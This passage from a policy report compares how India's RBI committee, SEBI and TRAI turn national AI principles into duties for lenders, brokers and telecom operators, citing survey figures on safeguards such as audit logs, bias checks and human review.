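In finance, the RBI committee wrote both the principles and the proposed duties. It grouped its 26 recommendations under six pillars rather than assigning each one to a sutra, so the last column of this table is again an inference.

| Pillar | Number | What the recommendations cover | Closest sutras |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | 5 | Shared data, a sandbox, funding, Indian models for finance, AI in public digital systems | Innovation over Restraint |
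| Policy | 4 | Adaptable rules, lighter compliance for inclusive lending, liability, a standing body on AI | Innovation over Restraint; Fairness and Equity; Accountability |
| Capacity | 4 | Training for firms and for regulators, shared good practice, rewards for responsible innovation | People First; Trust is the Foundation |
| Governance | 4 | Board-approved policies, data governance, controls over AI systems, product approval | Accountability |
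| Protection | 5 | Consumer protection, cybersecurity, simulated attacks, backup plans, incident reporting | Trust is the Foundation; Safety, Resilience and Sustainability |
| Assurance | 4 | Inventories of AI systems, audits, public disclosures, a compliance toolkit | Accountability; Understandable by Design |

Half of the recommendations would require little or nothing of an individual lender, because they concern what regulators, the government and the industry should provide. Most of the duties for lenders are in the last three pillars.

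The RBI published the report as a committee's advice, so ignoring a recommendation does not in itself break a rule. It is unclear how many of the 26 recommendations the RBI has since made binding. Lenders can act on some without waiting for the RBI. A bank's board could approve an AI policy at its next meeting, but a shared data platform depends on the government and regulators.

TRAI's draft for the telecom sector includes close counterparts to the board-approved policy, approval process and incident reporting that the RBI committee recommended for lenders fourteen months earlier. If TRAI makes them binding, they will become duties for phone companies.

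### One binding rule in the securities market

The Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) already has a binding rule on AI. Since February 2025, its regulations have made a firm that uses AI tools, whether it designed or bought them, solely responsible for the tools' output, for the privacy and security of investors' data, and for obeying the law.

If a stockbroker buys an AI adviser that recommends a risky fund to a client who asked for a safe one, the broker can't defend itself before SEBI by blaming the vendor.

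SEBI made this rule six months before the sutras appeared, so it isn't an application of them. But it is strong evidence that a regulator can impose accountability for AI without a new statute. The rule mainly determines who is responsible after something goes wrong. A broker could comply and still not explain the advice to the teacher, unless another rule required it.

### How far financial firms had to go in 2025

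The RBI committee's survey is a useful baseline for judging whether any of these proposals change what firms do. The RBI's supervision department surveyed 612 banks and other financial firms, and 127 of them, about 21%, reported using or developing AI. The questions about safeguards produced these results for the 127:

| Safeguard | Share | Approximate number of firms |
|---|---|---|
| Checks for bias, only during development | 35% | 44 |
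| A human in the loop | 28% | 36 |
| Audit logs | 18% | 23 |
| Tools that explain a model's results | 15% | 19 |
| Regular audits | 14% | 18 |

The firms were describing their own practices to their supervisor and had some reason to appear careful, so the true figures could be lower. The percentages also give a small lender the same weight as a very large bank, so they don't measure the share of customers who had these protections.

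The figure for explanation tools needs particular care because most of the AI in use consisted of fixed rules or fairly simple models. For example, a lender that refuses everyone with two missed payments in the past year can explain a refusal without calculating Shapley values. Low use of these tools is more worrying among firms with complex models, but the overall percentage doesn't separate those firms from the ones with simple systems.

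The figure for bias is worse than it looks, because a model can become unfair after its developers have finished. Suppose a lender tests its model on borrowers in large cities and then starts lending in villages, where many good borrowers have irregular incomes. The model would start refusing people it shouldn't, and the earlier test wouldn't show it. Of the safeguards in the table, regular audits would be the most likely to catch this, but only about 18 firms had them.

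If the RBI can introduce only one duty quickly, it should probably require audit logs. Auditors need them to check past decisions, reviewers to reconsider refusals, and borrowers to prove mistakes. The RBI could then ask the same kinds of firm the same questions every year and publish separate results for high-risk uses such as credit decisions.

### Why the same sutra produces different duties

The two sectors are closest on Accountability. The RBI committee, SEBI and TRAI all place responsibility on the firm that uses the AI, even if a vendor built it. The Guidelines would instead divide responsibility through graded liability. Sectoral regulators have little power over software vendors, so they leave the licensed firm to negotiate with its vendor.

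They differ more on People First. The RBI committee wanted customers to be able to reach a human representative, and people to be able to override AI. The reported telecom duty is for employees to monitor systems and intervene. Much of this difference comes from the number of decisions involved. A lender might refuse a few hundred applicants in a day and could have a person reconsider each one who objects, while an operator can't do that for millions of blocked calls. But this difference in volume doesn't apply to complaints. Reviewing a blocked laboratory's case on request is no harder than reviewing a rejected borrower's, so TRAI could adopt the RBI committee's version for complaints.

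The two regulators also apply Fairness and Equity differently. The RBI committee was concerned with who gets credit, and was willing to ease compliance for small loans to people whom banks hadn't served before. TRAI's draft covers whether a system's results are fair, but has no comparable measure for inclusion. This may be because a loan decision is about a particular person, while many network decisions affect everyone near a tower. Network decisions can still be unfair. A system that sends extra capacity wherever it earns the most revenue could leave a poor district with dropped calls every evening, without using any information about its residents.

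For Safety, Resilience and Sustainability, regulators in both sectors want incident reports, but for different kinds of failure. A faulty credit model harms borrowers one at a time, and the lender can often reverse a refusal, whereas a faulty system for managing network traffic can cut off a whole area at once, including its calls to ambulances. TRAI therefore has good reason to insist on prompt reports, and the lack of a deadline is a serious omission. CERT-In's six-hour limit for cyber incidents wouldn't fill the gap if the system failed without an attack.

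The RBI committee also wanted supervisors to be lenient about a careful lender's first error, but the reported telecom duties include no similar provision. TRAI could encourage operators to report near misses by promising not to penalise incidents that they report promptly and fix.

The widest gap is on Understandable by Design. The RBI committee wanted customers to know when they are dealing with AI, and firms to disclose how they use it. The telecom draft has no reported equivalent. Operators have a legitimate reason for some secrecy, because a spammer who learns that the filter blocks any number making more than 200 short calls an hour can stay under that limit. Banks have the same problem with fraud detection. But an operator could tell the laboratory that a filter has blocked its number, that the reason was its calling pattern, and how to get a person to review the decision, all without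 revealing the threshold.
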